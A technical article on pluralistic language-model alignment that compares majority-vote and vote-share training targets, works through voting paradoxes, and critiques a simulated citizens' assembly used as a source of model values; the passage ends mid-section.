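# Majority and distributional targets in pluralistic language-model alignment

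## The choice a divided population poses for model training

Pluralistic alignment is the part of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values) that deals with disagreement among the people a system serves. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models partly on human judgments about which answers are good, and on many questions those judgments conflict. Developers then have to decide whether the model should learn the majority view, the proportions in which people split, the range of defensible views, or the ability to adopt whichever view a user names.

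Suppose a city asks 100 citizens whether it should close its centre to private cars, and 55 say yes and 45 say no. The vote share of an option is the fraction of a panel or population that chooses it, so "yes" has a vote share of 0.55 and "no" has 0.45. These shares do not determine how a model that learns from the vote should answer the same question.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the mechanics in their draft textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities are positive and add up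 to 1. To extract an opinion, a researcher writes a prompt that stops where the answer should begin and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows that the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only words considered, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45 scores "yes" higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. To give "yes" a probability of 0.99, the model would have to score it about 4.6 higher than "no".

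A program can choose each word from a model's probabilities by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, or by sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 would answer "yes" in about 55 of 100 sampled runs, and in all 100 under greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin report that developers mostly use some form of sampling, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. A model's probabilities may match the population's proportions exactly, but users will see only "yes" if the program uses greedy decoding.

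### Hard and soft labels

The model gets its first probabilities from pretraining, where it predicts the next word across an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning trains the network further on new data, such as questions paired with the answers the developer wants. The training target for a question is the answer, or the probabilities over answers, that fine-tuning pushes the model to produce.

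A hard label gives a single correct answer per question. For the car vote, it would be "yes", or (1, 0) in numbers. A soft label gives a probability for each answer, here (0.55, 0.45).

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. With a hard label, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With a soft label, it is the average of that quantity over the possible answers, weighted by the label's probabilities. Training pushes each score with a strength equal to the label's probability minus the model's current one. If a model starts at 0.5 for each answer, a soft label of 0.55 for "yes" pushes the score of "yes" upward with a strength of 0.05, which falls to zero when the model reaches 0.55. A hard label of "yes" pushes with a strength of 0.5 at first and 0.45 when the model reaches 0.55, and the strength approaches zero only as the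 probability of "yes" approaches 1.

A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 has a nearly perfect loss of 0.01 against the hard label "yes". Against the soft label, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, its loss is 2.08, about three times the 0.69 it would get by matching that label.

Training on single-answer examples can still preserve the split in the population. If a developer put all 100 ballots into the training data separately, each with one answer, the average loss would be lowest when the model gave the majority answer a probability of 0.55, just as with the soft label. *Softmax Regression* gives the example of a blurry photograph that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. The model minimises its expected loss by assigning probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The other 45 citizens' answers are lost when somebody reduces the ballots to a winner before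 training and uses only that answer.

The choice of training label can have practical effects beyond opinion polling. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found that training which preserved disagreement among human raters reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on the raters' majority vote. They call their findings preliminary, and less toxic output does not prove that a model represents opinion more faithfully. I would not expect the same figure for other outcomes, but the choice of label clearly affected toxicity here.

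### Four targets for one vote

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argued that standard training on human preferences fits a model to an "average" preference and so treats the variation among people as noise. They named three ways a model could be pluralistic instead. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (In political science, the Overton window is the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a perspective that someone specifies, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population gives it.

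The majority-position target gives the option with the most votes probability 1 and every other option 0. It is the simplest way to turn a vote into a training target, so it belongs alongside their forms even though it is not one of them.

| Training target | What the model would do with the 55–45 vote |
|---|---|
| Majority-position | Answer "yes" with probability 1 |
| Distributional | Answer "yes" with probability 0.55 and "no" with probability 0.45 |
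| Overton | Set out, in one response, the reasonable positions for and against closing the centre |
| Steerable | Answer from the perspective it receives, such as that of a resident who puts access for people with limited mobility first |

Only the majority-position and distributional targets depend on the vote count, and a small change in the count can affect them very differently. If six citizens changed their minds and the vote went 49 to 51, the distributional target for "yes" would fall by 0.06, while the majority-position target would fall from 1 to 0. The Overton response could stay the same, since both positions would remain reasonable, and the steerable answer for any given perspective could also stay the same.

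Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one model can always satisfy all three of their definitions of pluralism. An Overton response must be long enough to include several answers, whereas a distributional target also works when the model can output only one word. A request for a "pluralistic" model is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies which definition applies.

### Whose votes count

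Each pluralistic target also needs a reference population, meaning the people whose opinions define success. Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism only with respect to a stated group. They ask who that group should be for a general-purpose system like ChatGPT but leave the question open.

The choice of which population to count can decide the majority answer. Suppose 50 of the 100 citizens live in the centre and 50 in the suburbs, and 40 of the central residents but only 15 of the suburban ones vote yes. The yes vote is then 55% in the city as a whole, 80% in the centre and 30% in the suburbs, so a model that follows the majority should answer "yes" for the city and "no" for the suburbs. If the 100 are a random sample of a large city, the usual 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points in either direction, so the vote does not establish which side has the majority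 among all residents.

Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, organises the whole literature around this point. Its scheme has two layers. The first is the objective, or what a model should do with disagreement, and it keeps the Overton, steerable and distributional forms. The second is the human reference, or whose judgments determine success: an aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup with some social or demographic attribute. A claim to pluralism can be tested only if it specifies both. The human reference matters because a model could reverse the two districts' figures, giving 30% support in the centre and 80% in the suburbs, and still get the correct city-wide figure of 55%. Wu and Bodhwani construct a similar case to show that a model can match a total without matching its parts.

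The survey covers 70 works and places 29 of them in a grid of objectives by human reference. Some works pursue more than one target, so the 29 produce 38 entries: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. Sorted by reference, 17 entries concern countries or regions, 14 concern subgroups and 7 concern aggregate populations. All four Overton entries concern aggregate populations. The survey found no work that tested whether a model covers the views that members of a particular country or subgroup support.

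These are counts of entries, not papers, and no second coder checked the classification. One of the four Overton entries is a borderline case, described in its own paper as distributional. The survey does not treat the figures as a census of the field. Even so, the Overton form is far behind in this collection, and reclassifying the borderline entry would widen the gap.

A reference population normally consists of people, but some researchers now use simulated citizens, which are language models prompted to answer as people with given demographic profiles. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) creates its respondents in roughly this way, by giving a model different sets of attributes, and Mazeika and colleagues have proposed a simulated assembly as a source of values for AI models. If the 100 voters on the car question were simulated, the figure of 55 would describe a model's output under certain prompts,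 and evidence would be needed to establish how it relates to the city. Wu and Bodhwani state that a plausible synthetic persona is not equivalent to a sampled respondent, and that generating many different personas does not reveal how common each kind of person is.

### Forecasting, discussing and acting

Which target is right depends a good deal on the model's job. Three jobs in particular are easy to run together.

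One use of a model is to forecast what people think. A council officer might want to know how residents would vote before the city pays for a poll. The forecast succeeds if the predicted shares match the real ones, so a confident "yes" is an error and the distributional target fits. Sorensen and colleagues recommend that target for uses such as trying out surveys and simulating populations. The model could give the forecast by answering "yes" in 55 runs out of 100, or by stating that about 55% of residents would agree. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating such measurements as interchangeable.

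A distributional target is poorly suited to discussing the question with a user. If 100 residents each asked a chatbot whether the city should close the centre, a model with this target would tell about 55 of them yes and about 45 of them no. The answers would match the split in opinion across the city, but no resident would learn from the conversation that there was another side. An Overton target looks better suited, and Sorensen and colleagues list advice-giving among its main applications.

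Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, say that in conversation a model should mark a view, including its own, as one of several reasonable ones when it is. It should also point out when the user's opinion conflicts with other reasonable opinions or with the evidence. But a resident who has already decided and wants help with a letter against the closure has named a perspective, so the steerable target fits better than a survey of both sides.

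The third job is choosing an action. Suppose the model controls the barriers around the centre. Each morning they must be either up or down, so the model cannot just give a balanced account of the arguments. If it sampled from the vote shares, it would close the centre on 55% of mornings, a policy that was not on the ballot. Sorensen and colleagues concede that such randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and Wu and Bodhwani accept that collapsing many judgments into one can be useful when a system must act. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) criticises the field's narrow conception of pluralism, but it also insists that public decisions still have to be made.

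A model that acts therefore needs a rule for turning a 55–45 split into a single act. The split does not determine which rule to use, though majority rule is the obvious candidate. Wu and Bodhwani separate describing what people believe from deciding what to do with those beliefs, and note that a policy aimed at fairness might put the worst-served group first. In the city, that could mean the residents who cannot manage without a car.

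The ballot may also be a problem, because it let the citizens answer only yes or no. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* points out that a model can match a distribution perfectly and still reproduce a fixed set of categories. Closing the centre with exemptions for disabled drivers might have won more support than either answer, but no target computed from the 100 ballots could recover that option.

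## Majority-position targets: how a narrow lean becomes a firm verdict

Under a majority-position target, a model learns only which option got the most votes. Take a yes-or-no question and write s for the vote share of "yes". The target probability of "yes" is 1 if s is above one half and 0 if s is below it. If s is exactly one half, the developer needs a rule for ties, such as tossing a coin or leaving the question out. Plotted against s, this target is a step, flat on both sides of one half, whereas a distributional target is a straight diagonal line. Because the step is flat above one half, a 51% vote for closing a city centre to cars produces the same label as a 99% vote.

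With more than two options, the winner may have far less than half the votes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. The majority-position target gives the minimum wage a probability of 1 and the options chosen by the other 45% a probability of 0. If the shares had been 28%, 24%, 24% and 24%, the leading option would still get a probability of 1, even though 72% of respondents chose something else.

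### Why a hard label pushes a model towards certainty

The cross-entropy loss determines what a model does with its label. Let t be the target probability of "yes" and q the probability the model gives it. The loss is

L(q) = −t ln q − (1 − t) ln(1 − q)

and its slope is

dL/dq = (q − t) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive whenever q lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as q − t. The loss falls as q rises towards t and increases once q passes it. The best fit is therefore q = t, which for a soft label is the vote share.

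With a hard label of "yes", t is 1 and the second term of the loss disappears, leaving −ln q, which keeps falling as q rises to 1. Softmax cannot produce a probability of exactly 1 from finite scores, so widening the gap between the scores always reduces the loss a little further. A probability of 0.999 requires a gap of about 6.9, and 0.9999 requires about 9.2. In practice, developers stop training after a limited number of passes through the data, and the model ends up short of certainty.

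*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) notes that a hard label may come from one annotator (a person who labels training data) or from a majority vote of several. The calculation is the same in both cases. Small panels are common in this work. For example, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) had five annotators label each tweet, trained a model to find arguments with unstated parts, and tried both hard and soft labels.

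Sharpening is any step that gives the leading option a higher probability than its vote share. Training on the 100 car-vote ballots one at a time would not cause it, because the split would be preserved. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows the same for a procedure that draws one observed vote for each example before each pass through the data. On average, this procedure minimises the same loss as soft labels. On CIFAR-10H, a set of images with labels from many people, it matched soft-label training when all the votes were available and did better when only a few votes per image were available.

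The derivation gives the best fit to each kind of label, but trained models can differ by less than it suggests. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) compared hard and soft labels on subjective tasks with three to five annotators per item and found little overall difference in the models' confidence. The soft-label models were somewhat less confident, especially where annotators disagreed, and came slightly closer to the annotators' distributions. With so few annotators, however, the soft labels are crude estimates of what a larger crowd would say.

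Soft labels allow a model to learn how annotators split, but do not ensure that it will. Two studies of abusive language also found that they had limited benefits. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), about 70% of the predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label and only 30% matched any annotator in the minority. Soft labels did not significantly improve accuracy on any group of disputed posts. The scoring may partly explain this. A model that gives "offensive" 0.55 and "hateful" 0.45 still predicts "offensive" when it has to name one class, so a score based on single predictions does not show whether it has learned the split. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic dialects, found that learning from soft labels or from individual annotators changed which comments a model got right more than how closely it agreed with the annotators overall.

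### Large panels and small ones

The label also depends on how many people voted. Suppose each citizen on a panel votes yes with probability 0.55, independently of the others. The number of yes votes then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that "yes" wins is the sum of the probabilities of every count above half. The table gives that chance for several panel sizes, with a second column for a yes probability of 0.52.

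| Panel size | "Yes" wins, true share 0.55 | "Yes" wins, true share 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 11 | 63% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 66% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 90% |

A large panel very reliably identifies which side has more support. The Condorcet jury theorem, a classic argument for majority voting on questions that have a correct answer, relies on the same arithmetic. But polling more people doesn't make the population less divided, and the share of yes votes in a panel of 1,001 will still be close to 0.55. The larger panel only increases certainty about which side leads, and a majority-position target trains the model to be that certain about the answer.

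The table also shows how much majority labels sharpen opinion across a training set. Suppose thousands of similar questions each have a true "yes" share of 0.55, each is put to a fresh panel, and a model cannot predict which ones will get a "yes" majority. The model's best probability for "yes" is then the share of questions labeled "yes". That share is 0.63 with panels of 11 and 0.999 with panels of 1,001. With panels of one, which is the same as training on individual ballots, it is 0.55, so there is no sharpening.

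Small panels have the opposite problem, because the label may be the less popular answer in the population. If 52% of the population would answer "yes" and the panel has ten members, "yes" wins about 43% of the time, "no" wins about 33% of the time, and about 24% of panels are tied. The label does not show this uncertainty. A model that always gave the more popular answer would match the label of an untied panel only 56% of the time, and two untied panels would agree with each other about 51% of the time, barely more than by chance. A developer would need a panel of about 1,700 citizens for "yes" to win 95% of the time, or about 270 if the true share were 55%.

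In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a panel size of ten for their simulated citizen assembly. They trained a small Llama model on the assembly's vote shares, so their training target was distributional. But they measured success against the assembly's majority vote. On 3,187 questions held back from training, the model's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 79.6%.

That is a large gain, though matching a 6–4 panel counts as much as matching a 10–0 panel. A model that gave every winning option a probability of 0.51 would score 100%. On the close questions, some labels would probably change if the assembly were run again with ten different citizens. The binomial figures only roughly estimate how many, because Mazeika and colleagues had their simulated citizens discuss each question before voting, and one model wrote everything they said.

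Soft labels from ten citizens are noisy too. At a true share of 52%, the share in a panel of ten has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. But a soft label records a 6–4 result as 0.6, so the training data gives the model some sign that the question was close, and the errors tend to cancel over many panels.

### Vote shares as the preferences of one agent

A trained model answers as a single agent, and researchers may then read its answers as that agent's own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues do this with utilities, which are numbers that express how much an agent values each outcome. They use a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies at random around an average, following a normal distribution. The probability that the agent prefers outcome x to outcome y is

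P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ).

Here μx and μy are the average utilities, σx² and σy² are their variances, and Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The bracketed quantity is the gap between the average utilities, scaled by how much the utilities vary.

Inverting the formula converts a choice probability into a gap. A probability of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of about 0.13, and a probability of 0.99 to a gap of about 2.33, which is about 18 times as large. A probability of 1 corresponds to no finite gap. If a city votes 55–45 and the model assigns the majority option a probability of 0.99, the model represents a slight lean as a strong preference.

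This could matter a lot for a model that makes trade-offs. Suppose 55% of residents would choose one new library over one new park. Mazeika and colleagues convert utilities into exchange rates by assuming that utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity. If each unit of the logarithm adds one scaled unit of utility, a utility gap of 0.13 makes a library worth about 1.13 parks, and a gap of 2.33 makes it worth about ten. The residents' votes are no evidence that they would give up ten parks for a library.

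Training on the unsharpened 0.55 would avoid that distortion, but even that number leaves out a lot of information. The table describes three towns of 100 people each, with gaps scaled as above. A positive gap means a resident leans towards "yes".

| Town | Residents' utility gaps | Share answering "yes" | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifferent | All 100 at +0.13 | 0.55 | +0.13 |
| Two camps | 55 at +3, 45 at −3 | 0.55 | +0.30 |
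| Strong minority | 55 at +3, 45 at −6 | 0.55 | −1.05 |

In the first town, hardly anyone minds which way the decision goes. In the second, either decision would leave a large group badly disappointed. In the third, the minority feels so strongly that the average utility gap favours "no", even though "yes" wins the vote. This average assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone, which many economists and philosophers dispute. A single agent with a choice probability of 0.55 looks like a resident of the first town, so anyone who reads a vote share as one agent's preference is assuming that the population is close to indifferent.

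Asking people more than once would separate the first town from the other two. A near-indifferent resident who answered afresh each time would repeat the same answer about half the time, while a resident of the second town would do so more than 99% of the time. The developer could also let people state their own uncertainty. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, each annotator gives a probability for each label. Near-indifferent residents would report figures around 0.55, and committed ones near 0 or 1. But the developer would have to keep the individual reports, because their average would be much the same in the first two towns.

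The cause of the disagreement affects whether sharpening does any harm. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a writer with no strong preference between two synonyms. Always choosing the slightly more popular one would make the writing less varied for no benefit. They also allow that giving extra weight to the majority can help when the variation is random error, since it removes noise in the way a majority vote does. In the set of human comparisons that they trained on, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that is thought to be noise. When groups really do want different things, the same step suppresses the smaller group's preference. (Slocum and colleagues are mainly concerned with sharpening by reward-based training, which can occur even if nobody counts the votes.)

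Some majority votes do not correspond to any single agent's utilities. Suppose three citizens rank a tram line, a library and a park. The first ranks them tram, library, park; the second library, park, tram; and the third park, tram, library. By two votes to one, the group prefers the tram to the library, the library to the park and the park to the tram. This is the Condorcet paradox, one of several that *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) analyses. Average utilities cannot form such a cycle, so a Thurstonian model must give at least one of the three majority preferences a probability of 0.5 or below. A model trained on the three majority labels would learn to answer like an agent with circular preferences, although none of the citizens has them.

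### Many questions at once

A chatbot that takes the majority position on every question can express a set of views that almost nobody holds. Suppose the city's residents split 55–45 on each of 20 questions, and a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answers to the others. The probability that a given resident is in the majority on all 20 is 0.55 to the power of 20, or about 6 in a million. A model that gave each majority answer with probability 0.99 would give all 20 in about 82% of runs.

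Few residents would give this exact set of answers, but it is still the most common of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. About 59% of residents would agree with more than half of its answers, about 25% with fewer than half, and the rest with exactly half.

Real opinions are correlated, which can make the share of residents who hold all 20 majority positions far higher or lower than 6 in a million. Suppose half the residents belong to a camp that takes the majority position on each question with probability 0.9, and the other half to a camp that takes it with probability 0.2. Every question still splits 55–45, but now about 6% of residents hold all 20 majority positions. Nearly all of them belong to the first camp, while members of the second camp agree with the model on about 4 of the 20 questions.

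Now suppose the camps swap probabilities on half the questions, so that each has a 0.9 probability of holding the majority position on ten questions and a 0.2 probability on the other ten. Every question still splits 55–45, but the share of people who hold all 20 majority positions drops to about one in 28 million. A developer who sees only the results of 20 separate votes cannot determine which of these cities produced them.

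Actual ballots show both effects. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes cases in which the combination of winning answers is the one that the fewest voters chose. Its main example is the California ballot of November 1990, which had 28 statewide propositions. Of the roughly 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots analysed, none matched the winning side on all 28.

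Chance alone could explain much of that. There are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, so most combinations were bound to get no votes, and a voter who abstained on any proposition could not match the winning side. But the votes were far from independent. About 1.7% of voters, roughly 31,000 people, voted no on everything, a combination that would be extremely rare if each answer were a coin toss.

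Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are a clearer case, since they allow only eight combinations. 26% of voters supported all three bonds and 25% opposed all three. Separate majorities accepted the first and third bonds and rejected the second, but fewer than 6% of voters chose that combination, making it the fifth most common of the eight. A model trained on the three majority labels would have favoured two bonds and opposed the other, a position held by few of the voters it was supposed to represent.

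The separate majorities may even contradict each other. Grandi gives an abstract example, which a city budget can illustrate. Suppose the city can afford both a tram line and a library only if it raises taxes. One citizen wants just the tram, another wants just the library, and a third wants both and accepts the tax. The city could afford what any one of them wants. But if they vote on each question separately, the majority approves the tram and the library and rejects the tax, a combination the city can't afford.

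Most people may disagree with most of the model's answers, even when each answer is the majority position. This result, known as Anscombe's paradox (Anscombe, 1976), makes rare combinations of answers a more serious problem. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates the paradox with five voters and three questions.

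| Voter | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" wins every question by three votes to two, yet voters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of the three results. If each voter supported a package of answers only when they agreed with most of it, the five would reject a package of three "Yes" answers by three votes to two and accept a package of three "No" answers.

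Most citizens can also disagree with the majority on most of the 20 questions. Suppose 80 of the 100 citizens each agree with the majority on 9 questions, spread evenly so that each question gets 36 of their votes. The other 20 citizens each agree on all but one question, a different one for each citizen, which adds 19 votes per question. Every question then splits 55–45, yet 80% of the citizens disagree with the majority position more often than they agree with it. I constructed this pattern, and a real electorate is unlikely to look like it. If the opinions were independent, most people would agree with most of the majority answers, as above.

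Ostrogorski's paradox is broader, because it occurs when the majority's package loses to at least one other package, whether or not that package is its opposite. The difference appears if we add a fourth question to the table and all five voters answer yes to it. The majority's package is now four yeses. It beats four noes by two votes to none, because voters 1, 2 and 3 agree with each package on two questions and abstain. But it loses to "no, no, no, yes" by three votes to two, because those three voters agree with that package on three questions.

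*Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* (Wagner 1983) shows that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side's share, averaged over the questions, is at least three quarters. The paradox requires more than half the voters to agree with fewer than half the results. Even if all the other voters agreed with every result, average agreement would be below three quarters, and average agreement equals the average winning share when nobody abstains. Baharav and colleagues show that Ostrogorski's paradox cannot occur either if the winning share is at least three quarters on every question. Twenty questions that each split 55–45 fall well short of both conditions.

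*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) cites a result that Anscombe's paradox also cannot occur if every two voters differ on less than about 41% of the questions. When the questions are independent and each splits residents 55–45, two residents differ on 49.5% of them on average, so this condition fails too.

If the paradox occurs, a developer can repair the package by departing from the majority on some questions. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that there is always a package that does not lose a yes-or-no vote and differs from the majority's on fewer than half the questions (at most 9 out of 20, for example). They also give an efficient method for finding such a package, although finding the one with the fewest changes is computationally hard.

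Their result assumes that all questions are equally important. Residents who depend on a car may care more about closing the centre than about the other 19 questions combined. Baharav and colleagues show that once voters weigh the questions differently, the guarantee fails, and any package that survives a vote may have to depart from the majority's position on most of what is at stake.

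## Simulated citizens and how much disagreement they show

When the citizens are simulated, a language model casts every vote, so the split may reflect the model more than any population. Keeping the full vote shares does not solve this problem, because a distributional target can only preserve disagreement that appears in the simulated votes.

### From census records to training labels

Mazeika and colleagues found that language models cluster in a narrow range of political views and value human lives unequally depending on nationality. They wanted to replace the values models acquire by default, and chose the citizens' assembly as a more defensible source. In such an assembly, ordinary people selected by lot discuss a contentious question before deciding it. The researchers used a language model to simulate the citizens. The procedure below comes from the first version of their paper, released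 in February 2025.

The researchers started with 373 outcomes, which are short statements about the world. Examples from their wider study are "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question asked which of two outcomes was more valuable. The dataset contained 15,932 of the 69,378 possible pairs, or about 23%.

For every question, the program drew ten profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Each profile listed a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. Because the profiles came from real records, they combined age, job and income in realistic ways. The program then added a political party to each profile, drawn from published figures for the person's state. Party was therefore linked to state, but within a state it was unrelated to age, ethnicity or income.

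Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played all ten citizens. Each citizen saw their own full profile and shorter descriptions of the others, which left out party, income and marital status. In each of the discussion's two turns, the program picked one of the ten at random, asked for one to three sentences on the question, and copied the reply into every citizen's record of the discussion.

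At most two of the ten citizens spoke about any question, so at least eight voted without having said anything. On about one question in ten, the program would have picked the same citizen twice, so only one spoke.

After the second turn, each citizen wrote a one-sentence summary of their thoughts and chose A or B. The fraction who chose A became the soft label. Over the whole dataset the model cast about 159,000 votes.

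The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 12,745 of the questions in a single pass. The main loss term was the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. To protect the model's general abilities, the loss also included a term for next-word prediction on a general set of instructions and replies, and a penalty on changes to the network's internal activations.

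### What the accuracy score measures

The researchers trained the model on vote shares but scored it by how often it preferred the option that won the assembly's vote. Its accuracy on this measure rose from 41.7% to 79.6%.

The rise shows that the model learned something about the assembly's preferences that carried over to new questions. But most of the outcomes in those questions had also appeared in training. Each outcome appeared in about 85 questions on average, so a random split would leave almost every test outcome in dozens of training questions. A model could do well by learning one approximate value for each outcome and comparing the values of the two outcomes in a question.

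The starting figure of 41.7% is strange because tossing a coin should get about half of two-way questions right, and with more than 3,000 test questions, bad luck cannot explain the gap. The original model may have disagreed with the assembly systematically, or the scoring may have counted some questions as errors whatever the model answered. Ties could have been scored this way, and Mazeika and colleagues give no rule for them. If one panel in six had tied and every tie counted as an error, a coin toss would score about 42%. This explanation is only a guess, but it shows how much the treatment of close votes can affect the score.

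Accuracy is a poor measure of dissent. A better one is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. With two options, it equals the gap between the model's probability of A and A's vote share. The table gives both measures for four imaginary models on three questions where A won 100%, 80% and 60% of the vote.

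| Imaginary model | Its probabilities of A | Accuracy | Average distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the vote shares | 1.00, 0.80, 0.60 | 100% | 0 |
| Sharpens every vote | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 100% | 0.20 |
| Barely leans towards the winner | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 100% | 0.29 |
| Is slightly off on each question | 0.95, 0.75, 0.45 | 67% | 0.08 |

The model that is slightly off has the lowest accuracy, yet it is much closer to the votes than two of the models with perfect accuracy. A model could score 79.6% whether it kept most of the assembly's dissent or erased it. The soft labels make it more likely that the dissent was kept, but the score cannot confirm this. The researchers already had the vote shares for the test questions, so they could have measured the model's distance from the votes without collecting more data.

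### The version without a discussion

Mazeika and colleagues changed the assembly substantially for the version they published at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

| | February 2025 version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15,932 | 12,746 |
| Citizens per question | 10 | 6 |
| Discussion before the vote | Two turns | None |
| Citizen's party | Drawn from figures for the state | Democrat or Republican, with equal probability |
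| Training label | Vote share | Vote share |
| Test | Majority vote | Majority vote |
| Accuracy before training | 41.7% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy after training | 79.6% | 90.6% |

The new version keeps the mixed design, so its figures are no better evidence about whether dissent is preserved than the old ones. The final accuracy is higher, but the gain from training shrank from 38 percentage points to 17 because the untrained model already agreed with the new assembly on nearly three quarters of the questions. In both versions, training cut the number of mismatches by about 65%.

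Removing the discussion also removed part of the case for an assembly. The first version argued that real assemblies reduce polarisation because their members discuss a question in several stages before deciding. The later version attributes this to each participant being able to contribute their own preferences, which is equally true of an opinion poll. Without discussion, the simulated assembly is a poll of six respondents per question. With only six votes, the smallest minority a label can record is 17%, and a view held by 5% of the population would be missing from about three quarters of the panels.

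The prompt now directly shapes how much the citizens disagree. It tells every citizen to stay consistent with the biases and beliefs of their profile, and it tells Democrats not to assume far-left ideologies and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. These party instructions are asymmetrical and partly determine how far apart the two parties stand. The equal draw of parties also leaves out independents and ignores the citizen's state. On a question that divided citizens strictly by party, 31% of the panels would tie, and the random draw of parties would decide the winner in the rest.

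The later version keeps the claim that training on the assembly reduces political bias. To test it, the researchers plotted the trained model on a map of preferences over 150 US policy proposals, alongside other models and more than 30 politicians and party averages. Most models are close together, and the trained model has moved away from them. But the same Llama-3.3-70B model that played the citizens also simulated the politicians. The map therefore shows how the trained model compares with Llama's simulation of American politics.

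### What a discussion does to the count

The discussion in the first version could have narrowed the range of opinions before anyone voted. All ten citizens read the same one or two speakers, and the same underlying model decided how each of them reacted. The ten votes were probably not independent, so they contained less information than ten separate interviews would.

There is a standard formula for this loss. If every pair of votes on a panel has a correlation of ρ, then n votes tell us as much about the population's split as

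n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ten citizens and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to 2.7. The panel would look like ten opinions and be about as reliable as three.

Correlated votes do not necessarily make the training target more extreme than the population's split. If 55% of a population favours A and each citizen after the first repeats the previous speaker, every panel is unanimous, for A 55% of the time and for B 45%. Each label is then 0 or 1, but the average over many similar questions is still 0.55, and a model trained on the labels would learn roughly that.

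It would be more serious if the citizens drifted towards a position that the underlying model favours, regardless of who spoke. The average label might then move from 0.55 to 0.8, and adding more panels would not reverse the shift. Among real people, a shift like that could be a good result, because an argument may have persuaded some of them. A simulated shift is harder to interpret, because the speakers, the listeners and the arguments all come from one model.

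Comparing the two versions of the assembly does not establish how much the discussion mattered, because the panel size, the method of drawing parties and the instructions also changed. A clean test would record the same citizens' votes before and after the discussion, and include a control group that reconsidered the question without reading anyone else's view. The control group would separate the influence of the speakers from the effect of asking twice.

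### Profiles that agree too much

Simulated citizens may agree too much even before they discuss anything. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) compared simulated Americans with the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of political opinion. (*Das Man* is the philosopher Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose views people adopt without reflection.) The researchers sorted 6,475 respondents by sex, race, education and religion, which gave 395 combinations, and gave each combination as a profile to GPT-4 and to Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

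The models answered two survey questions, one on abortion law and one on policy towards unauthorised immigrants. Li and colleagues calculated the probability of each option from the probabilities the models gave to words instead of collecting votes, so the results do not depend on how a program would choose between the options.

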